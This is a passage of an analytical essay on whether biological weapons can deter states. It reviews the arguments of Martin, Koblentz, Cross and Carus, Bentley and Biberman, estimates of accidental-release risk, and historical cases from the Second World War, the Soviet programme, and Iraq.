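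One holder's behaviour can also change another's. A first disaster might frighten the other holders into giving up their weapons, or it might start a round of retaliation. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a model, developed with cyberattacks in mind, in which a defender has only unreliable evidence about which of several possible attackers has struck. When one of them becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others have more reason to attack too.

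More holders also make attribution harder. Suppose the victim has only a list of equally likely suspects and blames one at random. With the other baseline estimates, p is 6 percent divided by the number of suspects, which is 1 percent with six suspects, 0.6 percent with ten and 0.12 percent with fifty. A real government would usually have more evidence and would be reluctant to punish a country that was probably innocent. Still, the example counts against Waltz's idea that owners would behave well for fear of wrongful blame, because that fear weakens as the number of owners grows.

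A government can lose control of its biological weapons without a terrorist raid, because the secrecy around a programme also hides it from the government itself. In May 1990 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, issued a secret decree to halt the work of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that developed the country's biological weapons. Koblentz recounts that Biopreparat's head, General Yury Kalinin, had inserted a loophole that preserved its funding, and then withheld the decree from the directors of the institutes. In the United States, CIA scientists kept a small stock of toxins that a presidential decision had required them to destroy, and Congress exposed this only in 1975. If the two superpowers could not fully control their programmes, newer and poorer owners may not do better.

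### Accidental release

Accidents may be a bigger danger than deliberate attacks. Carl Shulman argues this in *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?* (2020), a blog post that applies accident rates from American laboratories to the Soviet programme. One set of records showed about one accidental infection per 100 years of full-time work. Biopreparat and related organisations may have employed about 50,000 people for 20 years, or a million person-years (200,000 counting only scientists). At the American rate, the Soviet programme would have had 2,000 to 10,000 infections, most of them not fatal.

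The known accidents are at least consistent with a high rate. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. In 1971 a smallpox test in the Aral Sea infected ten people outside the programme, killing three, and the authorities vaccinated 50,000 to stop the outbreak. Shulman takes other cases from the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, but warns that the memoir's reliability is in doubt.

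Shulman argues that no pandemic followed because the programme worked overwhelmingly on diseases that could not cause one. Smallpox was the main exception, and there was a vaccine for it. He believes this was due more to the limits of 1980s technology than to Soviet restraint, because the programme tried to develop deadly pandemic agents and failed. If a similar programme succeeded today, accidents would be as frequent as they were then, but much worse.

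Shulman argues that accidental release is at least ten times more likely than intentional use. He thinks a state would release a pandemic that it expected to devastate its own population only in bizarre circumstances, so he takes the nuclear powers' record, less than one use in centuries for each of them, as an upper limit on the rate of deliberate use. The Soviet programme, by contrast, had several accidental releases into the community within a decade or so. The comparison applies only to weapons that would rebound on their owner, so it has little bearing on non-contagious agents or on a government that believes it can protect its own people.

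A release also may not cause a pandemic. Shulman cites estimates that a laboratory infection with a new, transmissible flu strain would have between a 5 and a 60 percent chance of spreading widely. His conclusion could be alarming or fairly mild, depending on where in that range the true figure lies.

Civilian research offers a rough check on the 1 percent figure. Klotz (2019) calculated the chance of at least one release into the community from fourteen institutions that had created especially worrying flu viruses, over five years of such research. Data from one American government programme gave 16 to 21 percent, and incident reports from the National Institutes of Health gave 68 to 87 percent. If the risk is equal and independent across institutions, these figures imply an annual risk per institution of about 0.3 percent from the first data set and roughly 2 to 3 percent from the second.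 One percent is therefore a reasonable guess for the chance of a release, though it is probably too high for the chance of a catastrophe.

*Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* reaches a more reassuring conclusion. It uses a simple model, also built on historical data, to predict that accidental pandemics will almost certainly be rarer over the next decade than pandemics that come from animals. Both this forecast and Shulman's worry could be right. The forecast extrapolates from a past in which few if any laboratories held a deadly pandemic weapon that could escape, so it would not apply to a world where dozens of secret programmes held one.

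Martin's theory is weakest against the argument about accidents, because caution about war does not prevent them. Better laboratory safety would help more than deterrence, and Shulman points out that independent researchers can work on safety without knowing where the secret programmes are.

### Are such weapons nearly impossible to deter?

More recent proponents of the argument argue that biotechnology and AI have changed the weapons themselves. The political scientist Yelena Biberman has written two articles about "genetic weapons", her term for genetically engineered biological weapons, and the articles support different conclusions.

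In *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare*, Biberman (2021) agrees with Koblentz that traditional biological weapons could not deter because their results were always uncertain. She expects new technology to remove that uncertainty, after which such weapons could deter even nuclear powers. An owner would then have to choose between revealing the weapon to help deter others and concealing it to preserve surprise. She predicts that states without nuclear weapons would tend to reveal it, while nuclear states would tend to conceal it because they already have a deterrent. She expects that most owners that used the weapons would do so covertly.

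If she is right, Koblentz's argument that uncertainty leads to secrecy fails at its first step, and the world looks more like the one Martin describes. Biberman also suggests that owners might not even need to prove that they have the weapon. Because the technology is so accessible, a statement of willingness to use it, with some sign of serious intent, might be enough. This seems doubtful, because if any government could make the threat without evidence, bluffing would be easy and rivals would soon learn to discount such statements.

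Her later article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* (2025), says that genetic weapons would be "nearly impossible to deter" because they could take countless forms, they are hard to detect, and their use is hard to attribute.

The variety of possible biological weapons makes deterrence by denial harder, because the defender doesn't know which ones to prepare for. It matters little for deterrence by punishment, because a government can threaten to retaliate for any mass killing by disease without knowing which disease it will be.

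Difficulty of detection matters more, but it partly conflicts with the weapon's usefulness. In the 2021 article, Biberman says the effects could be "assured, immediate, and massive", which is what a deterrent needs. In 2025, she stresses that an attack might leave no visible sign and go unnoticed for some time. One arsenal could contain both kinds of weapon, but a single attack can hardly be both overwhelming and unnoticeable. The victim of a larger attack will also search harder for whoever did it.

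The remaining argument concerns attribution, where the article is more careful than its summary. It says that an attack "may" be impossible to attribute, not that attackers can expect to escape. By the baseline numbers, an attacker has to believe that its chance of exposure is below about one in six. The claim also overlooks that an attacker's aims can reveal its identity. An army that spreads disease behind the front before an offensive reveals itself when the offensive begins, and a government that uses disease to extract a concession has to state its demand.

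An attacker that stays anonymous therefore usually gives up some of the gain. Suppose it could gain 10 by exploiting the attack openly but only 2 by staying hidden and letting its rival weaken. In the example where attribution is unlikely, the expected loss was 3, which is enough to deter an attack worth 2 but not one worth 10.

Specialists have not given up on deterrence either, though that doesn't prove it would work. Siegmann (2024), in *Deterrence without destruction*, calls punishment "inapplicable" to biological attacks because they are so hard to attribute, but argues that early detection and good preparation could deter them by denial. Giordano (2026), in *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats*, argues that deterrence against biological threats is urgently needed, citing China's spending of about $32 billion a year on the life sciences and biotechnology.

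Great powers have a lot to lose and usually want something they can't get anonymously, so "nearly impossible to deter" is too strong for them. It better describes a terrorist group that wants the deaths themselves, or a third party hoping to start a war between two others. The third party is the harder problem for nuclear rivals, because it gains the most when the victim retaliates against the wrong country.

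## The case that states will not want them, so little will change

Martin and Koblentz disagree about how biological weapons would affect deterrence, but both expect some states to want them. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus are much more doubtful in *Is a Biological Weapons Arms Race on the Horizon?* (2025). Cross is a former US intelligence official who worked on chemical and biological weapons, and Carus has studied past weapons programmes for decades. They conclude that advances in biology and AI are unlikely to start a biological arms race, because governments have rarely found these weapons useful and the ban discourages states from owning them.

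Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have organised a biological weapons programme since 1900. The number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War were the only large-scale use. Cross and Carus reason that if the weapons had been useful, states would have used them more often.

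These figures are less reassuring about great powers than about states in general, because the only two countries they list as capable of large-scale biological attacks are the United States and the Soviet Union. Even if most governments do not want such weapons, one or two large programmes could matter a great deal if they belong to nuclear rivals.

### Where intent comes from

Cross and Carus define intent as the political will to develop or use biological weapons. They think it depends on how useful the weapons seem, on pressures within the government, and on threats at home and abroad. In their view, usefulness has probably mattered most, although the mix of factors varies between countries and over time.

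Some of the pressure on governments to start programmes came from scientists such as Frederick Banting in Canada and Paul Fildes in Britain. These advocates knew that disease could in theory become a weapon, but they rarely had a clear idea of how an army would use it. Some governments therefore started programmes first and looked for a military use later.

Fear of a rival is harder to separate from other motives. Hitler had forbidden work on biological weapons, but the Allies believed Germany had a serious programme. Koblentz says this mistaken fear spurred Allied crash programmes. Cross and Carus agree that the Allies wanted to be able to retaliate, but they think American officials used poor intelligence about Germany mainly to justify a programme that scientific advisers already favoured.

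This history supports the claim that technology alone does not create programmes. But it also weakens the claim that states will avoid weapons they don't need, because it suggests that a few enthusiasts can start a programme without a clear purpose.

### A deterrent that nobody can announce

Cross and Carus argue that the almost universal treaty ban rules out a biological deterrent, because a state would have to announce that it had one. They say that only the United States and Egypt have disclosed a biological weapons capability while their programmes were active.

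Proponents of this view also doubt that two rivals could run a biological arms race as the superpowers ran a nuclear one. States rarely keep stockpiles of biological weapons, and large programmes have tended to rely on factories that could produce them when needed. A government therefore has no equivalent of a missile count for judging whether it is ahead or behind. Biological weapons also bring no prestige, since their owners have to hide them.

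Britain, France and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence. This is good evidence that a state with a secure nuclear arsenal has little need for a biological one. The evidence is weaker for a state that has lost confidence in its nuclear forces, like the one in the earlier example that is falling behind in AI. Such a state might settle for hinting at a biological weapon, although Cross and Carus think secrecy and the political damage from violating the ban limit the value of any hint.

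The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons is also weaker evidence that they are useless than it appears. The government publicly cited their unpredictable effects and lack of military value, but Koblentz says officials had also concluded that the weapons were destructive and accessible enough to pose a serious threat if they spread. The United States already had powerful nuclear and conventional forces, so it had little to gain from keeping biological weapons and a lot to lose if other countries copied it.

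### Technological determinism

Cross and Carus accuse people who predict a biological arms race of technological determinism, the belief that technology drives the adoption of weapons regardless of politics, economics, bureaucracy or society. An example would be concluding that states will build a weapon because AI could make it easier to build. The main evidence Cross and Carus give against this reasoning is that the number of known state programmes has not risen despite enormous progress in the life sciences.

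They also stress that a military programme needs money, facilities, organisation and experience, as well as scientific knowledge. They call the effect of AI on the biological threat "untested and unproven", particularly for people with little or moderate skill. That judgement dates from October 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The judgement also has limited bearing on great powers, which can hire experts.

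The accusation is fair against anyone who thinks cheap weapons spread automatically, but it does not refute the narrower claim that AI could make biological weapons more useful. Cross and Carus themselves say that usefulness has probably influenced governments most, and that even potential capabilities can shape intent.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between making a weapon cheaper and making it better. Suppose a biological weapon would be worth 20 to a government if it worked perfectly. Technical problems, such as unpredictable effects, reduce that value by 18. The political damage from breaking the ban subtracts another 10, and the cost of the programme subtracts 5. The net value is 20 − 18 − 10 − 5 = −13, so the government doesn't want the weapon. If AI made the programme free, the net value would still be −8. But if AI also reduced the technical problems from 18 to 5,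 the net value would be +5.

The lack of new programmes during decades of scientific progress may only show that lower costs were not enough to prompt them. Inkstick's *Norms Against Bioweapons Use Are Unraveling* argues that new technology is now also removing some technical problems, including the risk of attackers infecting themselves. If so, the twentieth-century record will be a poor guide to whether states will want these weapons.

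However, states avoid these weapons partly for political reasons, which better technology would not remove. A state that had them would still be breaking a treaty and would still have to hide them. AI might therefore make biological weapons more useful for surprise attacks without making them much better deterrents. That would be worse for strategic stability than either a weapon nobody wants or one that openly deters.

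### Usefulness or taboo?

Michelle Bentley, a scholar of international relations, argues instead in *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2023) that governments reject biological weapons because people find them so disgusting and immoral. Disease invades the body, victims cannot run away from it, and contagion can spread the harm indiscriminately. She thinks explanations based on military usefulness overlook the force of this reaction.

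As evidence, she cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which calls the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". An American ambassador who supported the treaty spoke of getting the taboo "on the books". She also notes that the United States did not restart its programme after learning that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty on a huge scale.

Cross and Carus think states have avoided biological weapons more because the weapons lack usefulness than because of the norm against them. They accept that the norm matters, and list the weapons' bad reputation as one of two main reasons states have avoided them. But they argue that states readily ban weapons that seem useless, especially when doing so gains them diplomatic standing. They add that the number of known programmes has not increased, even though the norm has arguably come under more challenge in recent years.

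Most of this evidence fits both explanations, since a government could have declined to copy the Soviet programme because it found biological weapons repugnant or because it found them useless. The two causes also overlap. Cross and Carus say the weapons are useless as deterrents partly because the ban prevents states from announcing them, so the norm is part of what makes them useless. If the norm collapsed, states could announce a biological deterrent more easily, which would make it more useful.

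The disagreement matters for predictions about AI. If states have held back mainly because the weapons worked badly, better weapons could change their minds quickly. If they have held back out of disgust, they might continue to do so even if the weapons improve. Bentley acknowledges that more destructive, targeted or efficient weapons could erode the taboo, but she considers this fear too pessimistic and thinks COVID-19 has strengthened the taboo. Cross and Carus are confident that little will change, but if AI improves the weapons, the explanation they prefer gives less reason than Bentley's to expect continued restraint.

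Their partial answer is that no state would have an interest in deliberately releasing a pandemic agent, because COVID-19 showed that a pandemic is unpredictable and uncontrollable. On this argument, states would reject such weapons because they are not useful, rather than out of disgust. Like Shulman's similar point, it covers only weapons that would also harm the state that used them.

### Have states used them as substitutes for nuclear weapons?

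Writers often call biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb", meaning that states turn to them when they cannot get nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Narang, in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014), tested this idea with data on which states had sought or owned nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They found that states with nuclear weapons were less likely to start seeking the other two, and took this as support for the idea.

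Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, found serious problems with that result. In the earlier data, five of the nine nuclear powers already had biological weapons when they acquired nuclear ones. These states could not start seeking weapons they already had, so the lack of new pursuit did not show that nuclear weapons had met their needs. The data also overstated how many states had sought or held biological weapons. Horowitz and Narang counted 16 states that pursued them and 11 that possessed them between 1945 and 2000. After checking the original sources, Poor Toulabi counted 10 and 6 between 1946 and 2010.

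If biological weapons were a substitute for nuclear weapons, states seeking nuclear weapons should be more likely to start seeking biological ones, and states that already have nuclear weapons should be less likely to. Poor Toulabi repeated the statistical test with the new data and concluded that neither effect was significant. A country's wealth made no substantial difference either, which counts against the "poor man" part of the phrase.

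One result fits this conclusion less well. In the simpler version of the test, states seeking nuclear weapons were about 2.6 times as likely as others to start seeking biological ones, a statistically significant difference. The effect was smaller and no longer significant after adjusting for factors such as wealth, alliances and treaty membership. Even the simpler result might only mean that some insecure or ambitious governments want every powerful weapon they can get.

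With so few programmes to study, the test could easily miss a real effect. It also concerns when states start programmes, so it does not contradict the decisions of Britain, France and the United States to give theirs up and rely on nuclear weapons. And because it covers a period when biological weapons were poor substitutes for nuclear ones, it cannot show what states would do if AI made them good substitutes.

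Members of the Biological Weapons Convention were also about 79 percent less likely to start seeking biological weapons, and states with a nuclear-armed ally were about 59 percent less likely. The treaty result gives Bentley some support, although states that do not want the weapons are also more likely to join. States with a nuclear-armed ally may feel less need for a deterrent of their own, or their allies may press them not to build one. If they feel less need because they are protected, demand for biological weapons could rise as states lose faith in their allies' protection.

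Poor Toulabi also examined combinations of causes and found that facing a nuclear-armed enemy played only a limited role. When rivals did matter, they usually had chemical or biological weapons or stronger conventional forces. This suggests that some states wanted biological weapons to respond to a rival's similar weapons or to help a weaker army, not as a general deterrent.

### States that might want them anyway

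Koblentz anticipated much of Cross and Carus's argument more than twenty years earlier. He calls the idea that biological weapons lack military usefulness a myth that grew out of the American decision of 1969. A calculation that made sense for the United States need not hold for a weaker country that wants to overturn the existing order. Iraq, for example, experimented with biological warheads for short-range rockets near the end of its long war with Iran.

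He also considered the objection that states will keep holding back because they have in the past. He replied that the restraints had weakened, because most of the states then suspected of developing the weapons had joined the treaty anyway and new biotechnology was making the weapons easier to produce and use. He noted that the number of suspected states had risen from four in 1972 to thirteen by 2002.

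That last figure is weak evidence, because suspicions are often wrong. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), the most comprehensive unclassified study found that 44 countries had come under suspicion since 1915. Eighteen of them probably never had a programme, three only considered one, and 23 had or probably had one. Libya was on the American list of suspects in 2002, but Poor Toulabi reports that British and American experts later found that it had no biological programme.

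Cross and Carus accept that some states see a use for biological agents, and they expect covert operations such as assassination, sabotage and attacks on an enemy's crops or livestock. Cross had already described biological weapons as mainly a tool of assassination and special forces in a 2021 essay for War on the Rocks. Their disagreement with Koblentz is therefore largely about scale. Small covert attacks would not threaten a great power's survival, but one could still cause a crisis if the victim mistook it for the start of something larger.

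### How many programmes are hidden?

Cross and Carus say that the number of states thought to be pursuing biological weapons is at an all-time low. The US government's 2025 compliance report named two countries with offensive programmes and raised concerns about two more. But Cross and Carus admit that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect covert programmes, especially small ones, because the research looks almost the same as civilian science.

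This admission makes the low number much less informative. Four known programmes imply about five in total if agencies detect 80 percent of them, but about twenty if they detect only 20 percent. Some of the four may not be real, which would lower both estimates.

The comparison with the past is also uneven. Historians know about many programmes of the 1970s and 1980s because of defectors, declassified documents and the fall of governments. A truth commission examined South Africa's programme, for example, only after apartheid ended. No one has had decades to uncover the programmes of the 2020s, so today's count would probably look low even if the actual number had not changed.

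Cross and Carus answer that large military programmes are easier to spot, because they need special weapons, dedicated units, training and written doctrine. This is reasonable for an arsenal meant for fighting a major war, but they acknowledge that American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme, the largest in history. Koblentz adds that the United States failed to identify Iraq's main production plant before the 1991 Gulf War.

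AI could make detection even harder if it allowed a small team to do work that once needed a large organisation. A great power might then have a serious programme without the signs that Cross and Carus expect. Its rivals could keep believing that nobody wanted biological weapons until a defector, an accident or an attack proved otherwise.

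## Whether biological weapons have deterred anyone so far

If Martin is right, some government should have held back because it feared biological retaliation. If Koblentz is right, states with biological weapons should have hidden them and gained no protection from them. If Cross and Carus are right, governments should have found they could manage without biological weapons.

A fair test of whether biological weapons have deterred anyone requires an adversary that wanted to attack, believed the weapon existed and had no stronger reason to hold back. There are only a handful of historical cases, and in most of them the adversary did not believe the weapon existed.

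### The Second World War

The United States, Britain and Canada had biological weapons programmes during the Second World War, partly to be able to retaliate against a German attack. *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* (Pilch and Pomper, 2020) quotes a June 1943 speech in which President Franklin Roosevelt said the country would not use "such weapons" unless its enemies used them first. That amounted to a deterrent threat, and Germany never attacked with biological weapons.

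The threat probably did not deter Germany, because Hitler had forbidden work on the weapons and there was no German attack to prevent. It is also unclear how much the Germans knew about the threat. Koblentz says each side had poor intelligence about the other's facilities, scientists and agents.

Japan had biological weapons and used them against China, which had nothing comparable. Pilch and Pomper put the deaths from these attacks as high as several hundred thousand. Japan made no similar attack on the United States, which was also developing biological weapons. Deterrence would explain the difference, but so would distance or Japanese doubts about the weapons. Japan had reason for such doubts, since Pilch and Pomper report that one of its attacks in 1941 caused nearly 10,000 cases of cholera and 1,700 deaths among its own troops.

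Japan's programme did not protect Japan either. The American military grossly underestimated the programme until officers questioned captured personnel during and after the war, so fear of it can hardly have influenced American plans.

The Allied programmes influenced the Soviet Union, but not in the way their founders intended. Pilch and Pomper say that Soviet work, which began in the 1920s, accelerated after the war and the revelations about the Japanese, American, British and Canadian programmes. A mistaken fear of Germany had helped to produce real Allied weapons, which then helped to spur the Soviet programme. This is a security dilemma, and it is some evidence against the idea that biological deterrents make rivals more cautious.

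### The American renunciation

By 1969 the United States had come closer than any other country has to an open biological deterrent. Its programme was public knowledge, and its generals defended it as a way to prevent attacks. At a National Security Council meeting with President Nixon on November 18, 1969, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said of the biological programme that "its major value is deterrence", according to minutes reproduced in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014).

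Wheeler argued that the programme was cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start work within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years. He also told Nixon that no country had ever been the first to use chemical weapons against an enemy that also had them.

Koblentz's list of twentieth-century cases mostly supports this. Italy used gas against Ethiopia, Japan against China, and Egypt against royalist forces in Yemen. Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s also fits. Koblentz's own lesson from the list is that the state that started the fighting was always the first to use gas. Both readings can be correct if aggressors use gas mainly when the victim can't reply in kind, which would give Martin some support. But the pattern suggests only that chemical weapons deter chemical attacks,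 not that they deter invasions. It also may not apply to biological weapons, because the victim of a gas attack can reply much faster than the victim of a disease.

Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, raised the problem of speed at the meeting. He thought incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two. In an October summary, the National Security Council staff had concluded that retaliation in kind "could not be timely or effective", because the enemy would have so long to prepare its defences. They also found no clearly defined military use for lethal biological agents, which would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war.

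Wheeler offered little resistance. He said the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they wanted minimal defensive research. Every other agency already favoured limiting research to defence. On November 25, Nixon renounced biological weapons. He extended this to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

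According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years, so technical failure does not explain his decision. His officials thought nuclear weapons were enough, and they feared that biological ones would spread to weaker rivals.

Nixon's officials considered chemical and biological weapons in the same month and thought only a chemical deterrent was worth having. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which recorded Nixon's decision, kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It renamed the biological half of the old programme "The Biological Research Program".

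According to the staff summary, opponents of a chemical arsenal suggested that a nuclear threat against chemical attack might be more credible if the United States had no chemical weapons. If a country has a milder option than nuclear retaliation, its enemy may expect it to choose that option. If the same holds for biological weapons, giving them up could increase p, the chance of retaliation, for a nuclear response, which would do the most damage.

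Wheeler worried that a nuclear reply could lead to nuclear escalation, and a president who feared escalation might not reply at all. The officials did not resolve this disagreement. It matters because, in the earlier table, the threat of a nuclear reply worked only if the attacker thought leaders were reasonably likely to order one.

Mauroni thinks that chemical and biological weapons gave both superpowers a credible deterrent and a buffer between conventional and nuclear war. His documents show that American officials wanted this effect, but not that Soviet leaders held back because of it. The thousands of American nuclear weapons would explain Soviet restraint just as well.

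### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme. *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism* (Chyba and Greninger, 2004) describes an illegal programme "on a continental scale" that employed tens of thousands of people. The defence ministry controlled it through a new directorate, which also set up Biopreparat.

Moscow may have expanded its programme because it thought the Americans were lying about ending theirs. In his memoir, Ken Alibek recalls that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American programme was being hidden more deeply. The US National Security Council staff had foreseen such doubts, and wrote that a defence-only policy would be credible only if the government settled the future of Pine Bluff, the fate of the stockpiles and the "openness" of Fort Detrick, the main research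 centre. However, Alibek joined the Soviet programme after the expansion had begun, so his recollection is better evidence of what its scientists believed than of why the leadership acted.

Pilch and Pomper say instead that the treaty, which arrived at about the same time as genetic engineering, gave Moscow a chance to gain a military advantage. Their explanation makes most sense if Soviet leaders largely believed that the Americans had ended their programme, because a secret programme gives a bigger advantage when the rival has stopped.

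A ban has looked like an opportunity before. Koblentz notes that the Soviet Union also began new biological work in the 1920s, after the Geneva Protocol. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who built Japan's programme, reasoned that his country would benefit from the weapons because the rest of the world opposed them.

It is unclear from the evidence which explanation is right, and both motives may have been present. In either case, the American renunciation did not lead the Soviet Union to show restraint. This counts against the expectation that great powers will lose interest in biological weapons once one of them declares the weapons useless.

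The purpose of the Soviet weapons is also uncertain. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) says that the systems the military produced were for aircraft that could reach Alaska but not the continental United States. It finds no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile, and infers that the targets must have been China and NATO forces in and around Europe.

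The Soviet programme never perfected missile warheads for its biological weapons, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The article says such gaps suggest that Soviet leaders were conflicted about how and when to use the weapons, and mentions a theory that the weapons were meant for sabotage. A detailed history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas also rejects a claim about biological bomblets for the SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Earlier writers had suggested that the weapons had a longer range. Koblentz, for example, included the Soviet Union among the states that had developed "aircraft- and missile-delivered" biological weapons for use against cities and farms.

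The later research is more convincing because it draws on evidence that earlier writers did not have. It does not rule out shorter-range missiles or covert attacks. But if the Soviet Union had no biological weapon that could reach most American cities, its programme never created a biological version of mutually assured destruction.

Pilch and Pomper cite several insiders who thought the Soviet programme may have focused on China in the late 1960s. Clashes along the two countries' border of about 4,300 kilometres turned into open fighting in 1969. Moscow publicly threatened a pre-emptive nuclear strike on China's young nuclear programme, and privately considered one. Soviet weapons scientists later said that China's much larger population had been a major reason for their work. Weapons meant to offset that advantage could have been for fighting a war or for deterring one. To deter China,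 Moscow would have had to let Beijing know about them, and Pilch and Pomper describe no such warning.

The United States did not know enough to be deterred. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, planned to tell the November 1969 meeting that knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited". An American interagency report the next year called useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiling "nonexistent". This changed only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American intelligence then doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet biological warfare facilities.

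*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, concludes that the Soviet government spent billions of rubles on a programme that "added nothing to the country's security". This seems right about deterrence, because the programme, the largest of its kind in history, was almost invisible to NATO for nearly twenty years.

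### North Korea and Iraq

North Korea is the clearest example of a state that overestimated its own deterrent. In the late 1960s it counted on its chemical and biological weapons as a deterrent, but the Americans did not know about them. Koblentz says the forceful American reaction led the North Korean leadership to moderate its behaviour and reconsider the weapons' value as a deterrent.

The weapons therefore made their owner bolder without making its opponent more careful. Martin's argument does not account for this, because Martin assumes that both sides know roughly what the owner could do. But the case is weak evidence, because Koblentz describes it in a footnote based on one specialist's account, and nobody can separate the effect of the biological weapons from that of the chemical ones.

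In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a secret reserve of mobile missiles. Their commanders had advance authority to launch them if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. In Wohlstetter's terms, this was a serious attempt at a second-strike force, because the missiles were hard to find and the commanders could launch them in those circumstances without further orders.

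Israel and the United States did not know about Iraq's reserve of biological weapons, so fear of it cannot explain why neither used a nuclear weapon against Baghdad.

The second launch condition was especially dangerous because air forces often try to cut an enemy's communications. The coalition could have isolated a missile commander without knowing that this might trigger a chemical or biological attack. Iraq had accepted the risks of a nearly automatic response but gave up its deterrent benefit by keeping it secret.

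Deterrence may not have been the main purpose of these weapons. Iraq said in 1995 that it had developed them as a deterrent, but a government caught with banned weapons has an obvious reason to call them defensive. Koblentz reports that United Nations inspectors also found evidence of plans for surprise attacks.

### A deterrent that did not exist

The best test of Martin's argument may be the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, although Iraq turned out to have no biological weapons. Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, and American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had them. The United States was threatening the Iraqi government's survival, about as vital an interest as a government can have. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so if the United States had held back, nuclear deterrence could not have been the reason.

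The United States vaccinated its soldiers and invaded Iraq, although by Martin's reasoning even a small chance of devastating biological retaliation should have made it hesitate. Iraq's supposed weapons were also a large part of the public case for the war. In the inequality pC > B, they may have raised the expected benefit of attacking (B) more than the expected cost (pC). Koblentz predicted this pressure for preventive war.

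This case is limited evidence. Iraq was far weaker than the United States and had no missile that could reach an American city, so C may have looked tolerable. A great power with a biological weapon that could reach its rival's cities would be in a different position. Iraq also denied having the weapons that Washington accused it of hiding, so it made no explicit threat that might have frightened Washington. Still, the United States attacked even though it believed Iraq had the weapons.

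### Leaders who do not know what they have

Secrecy also kept information from the governments that owned the weapons. The Soviet biological programme had a higher security classification than the nuclear one. In March 1990, after Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain asked the Soviet government to end the biological programme. Gorbachev issued his secret decree two months later, but the head of Biopreparat evaded it. Koblentz says the decree's main effect was to hide the work better from the civilians in the Kremlin. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, thought that the people at the top "probably did not know everything", because they had no reliable way to check what the military and the KGB told them.

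Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president after the Soviet collapse, publicly admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to offensive work, but he had similar trouble getting the military to comply. CISSM says the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that the programme had closed.

The problem extended beyond the Soviet system. South Africa's programme, Project Coast, ran from 1981 to 1993 under a military committee. According to the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the committee approved large sums for work its members did not understand. Koblentz adds that the programme's managers misled President F.W. de Klerk, and later President Nelson Mandela, about its offensive purpose. Nixon said in 1969 that his review of the American programmes was the first thorough one by a president. He remembered the subject as "taboo" during his eight years on the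 National Security Council under Eisenhower. In 2001, reporters revealed secret biodefence projects at the CIA and the Defense Department, some of which the agencies had not reported to the National Security Council.

A leader's ignorance of his own country's biological weapons programme could be very dangerous in a crisis. Suppose two nuclear powers were close to war and an unexplained disease broke out among one side's troops. That side's president might call the other leader, who would sincerely say that his country had no biological weapons. If a defector had already described the programme in detail to the president's intelligence agencies, the denial would look like a lie, and perhaps like preparation for a larger attack.

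The poorly informed leader also could not promise to stand down forces he had never heard of, or rule out that some officer had launch authority like that of the Iraqi missile commanders.

Leaders who know that they have biological weapons may still misjudge them. Koblentz warns that officials without good information or expertise could put too much faith in the weapons as a deterrent, or wrongly expect to use them without getting caught. The people best placed to correct these mistakes run the programme and have an interest in protecting its budget. Secrecy and self-interest have also affected nuclear weapons programmes, but American and Soviet leaders knew that their countries had nuclear missiles.

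### What so small a record can show

The hidden programmes are good evidence that states keep biological weapons secret and that secrecy prevents the weapons from deterring anyone, but they are almost no evidence about Martin's central claim. Whether a biological deterrent works 90 percent of the time or only 10 percent when the enemy knows about it, Iraq's secret reserve would have deterred nobody in 1991, so its failure to deter gives no reason to prefer either figure.

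The 2003 invasion is more informative, but it is only one case. Suppose Martin and Koblentz are initially equally likely to be right. If an attack like this one would be 20 percent likely under Martin's theory and 80 percent likely under Koblentz's, the invasion should raise the probability that Koblentz is right from 50 to 80 percent. But Iraq was weak and the United States was determined to disarm it, so perhaps an attack was 60 percent likely even if Martin is right. The probability that Koblentz is right then rises only to about 57 percent.

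Successful deterrence is also much harder to observe than failure. A government that considers an attack and decides against it may leave no record, or may have had several reasons. If a biological weapon did once prevent a war, historians might not know. A state that was never attacked can also easily, and wrongly, credit its weapons.

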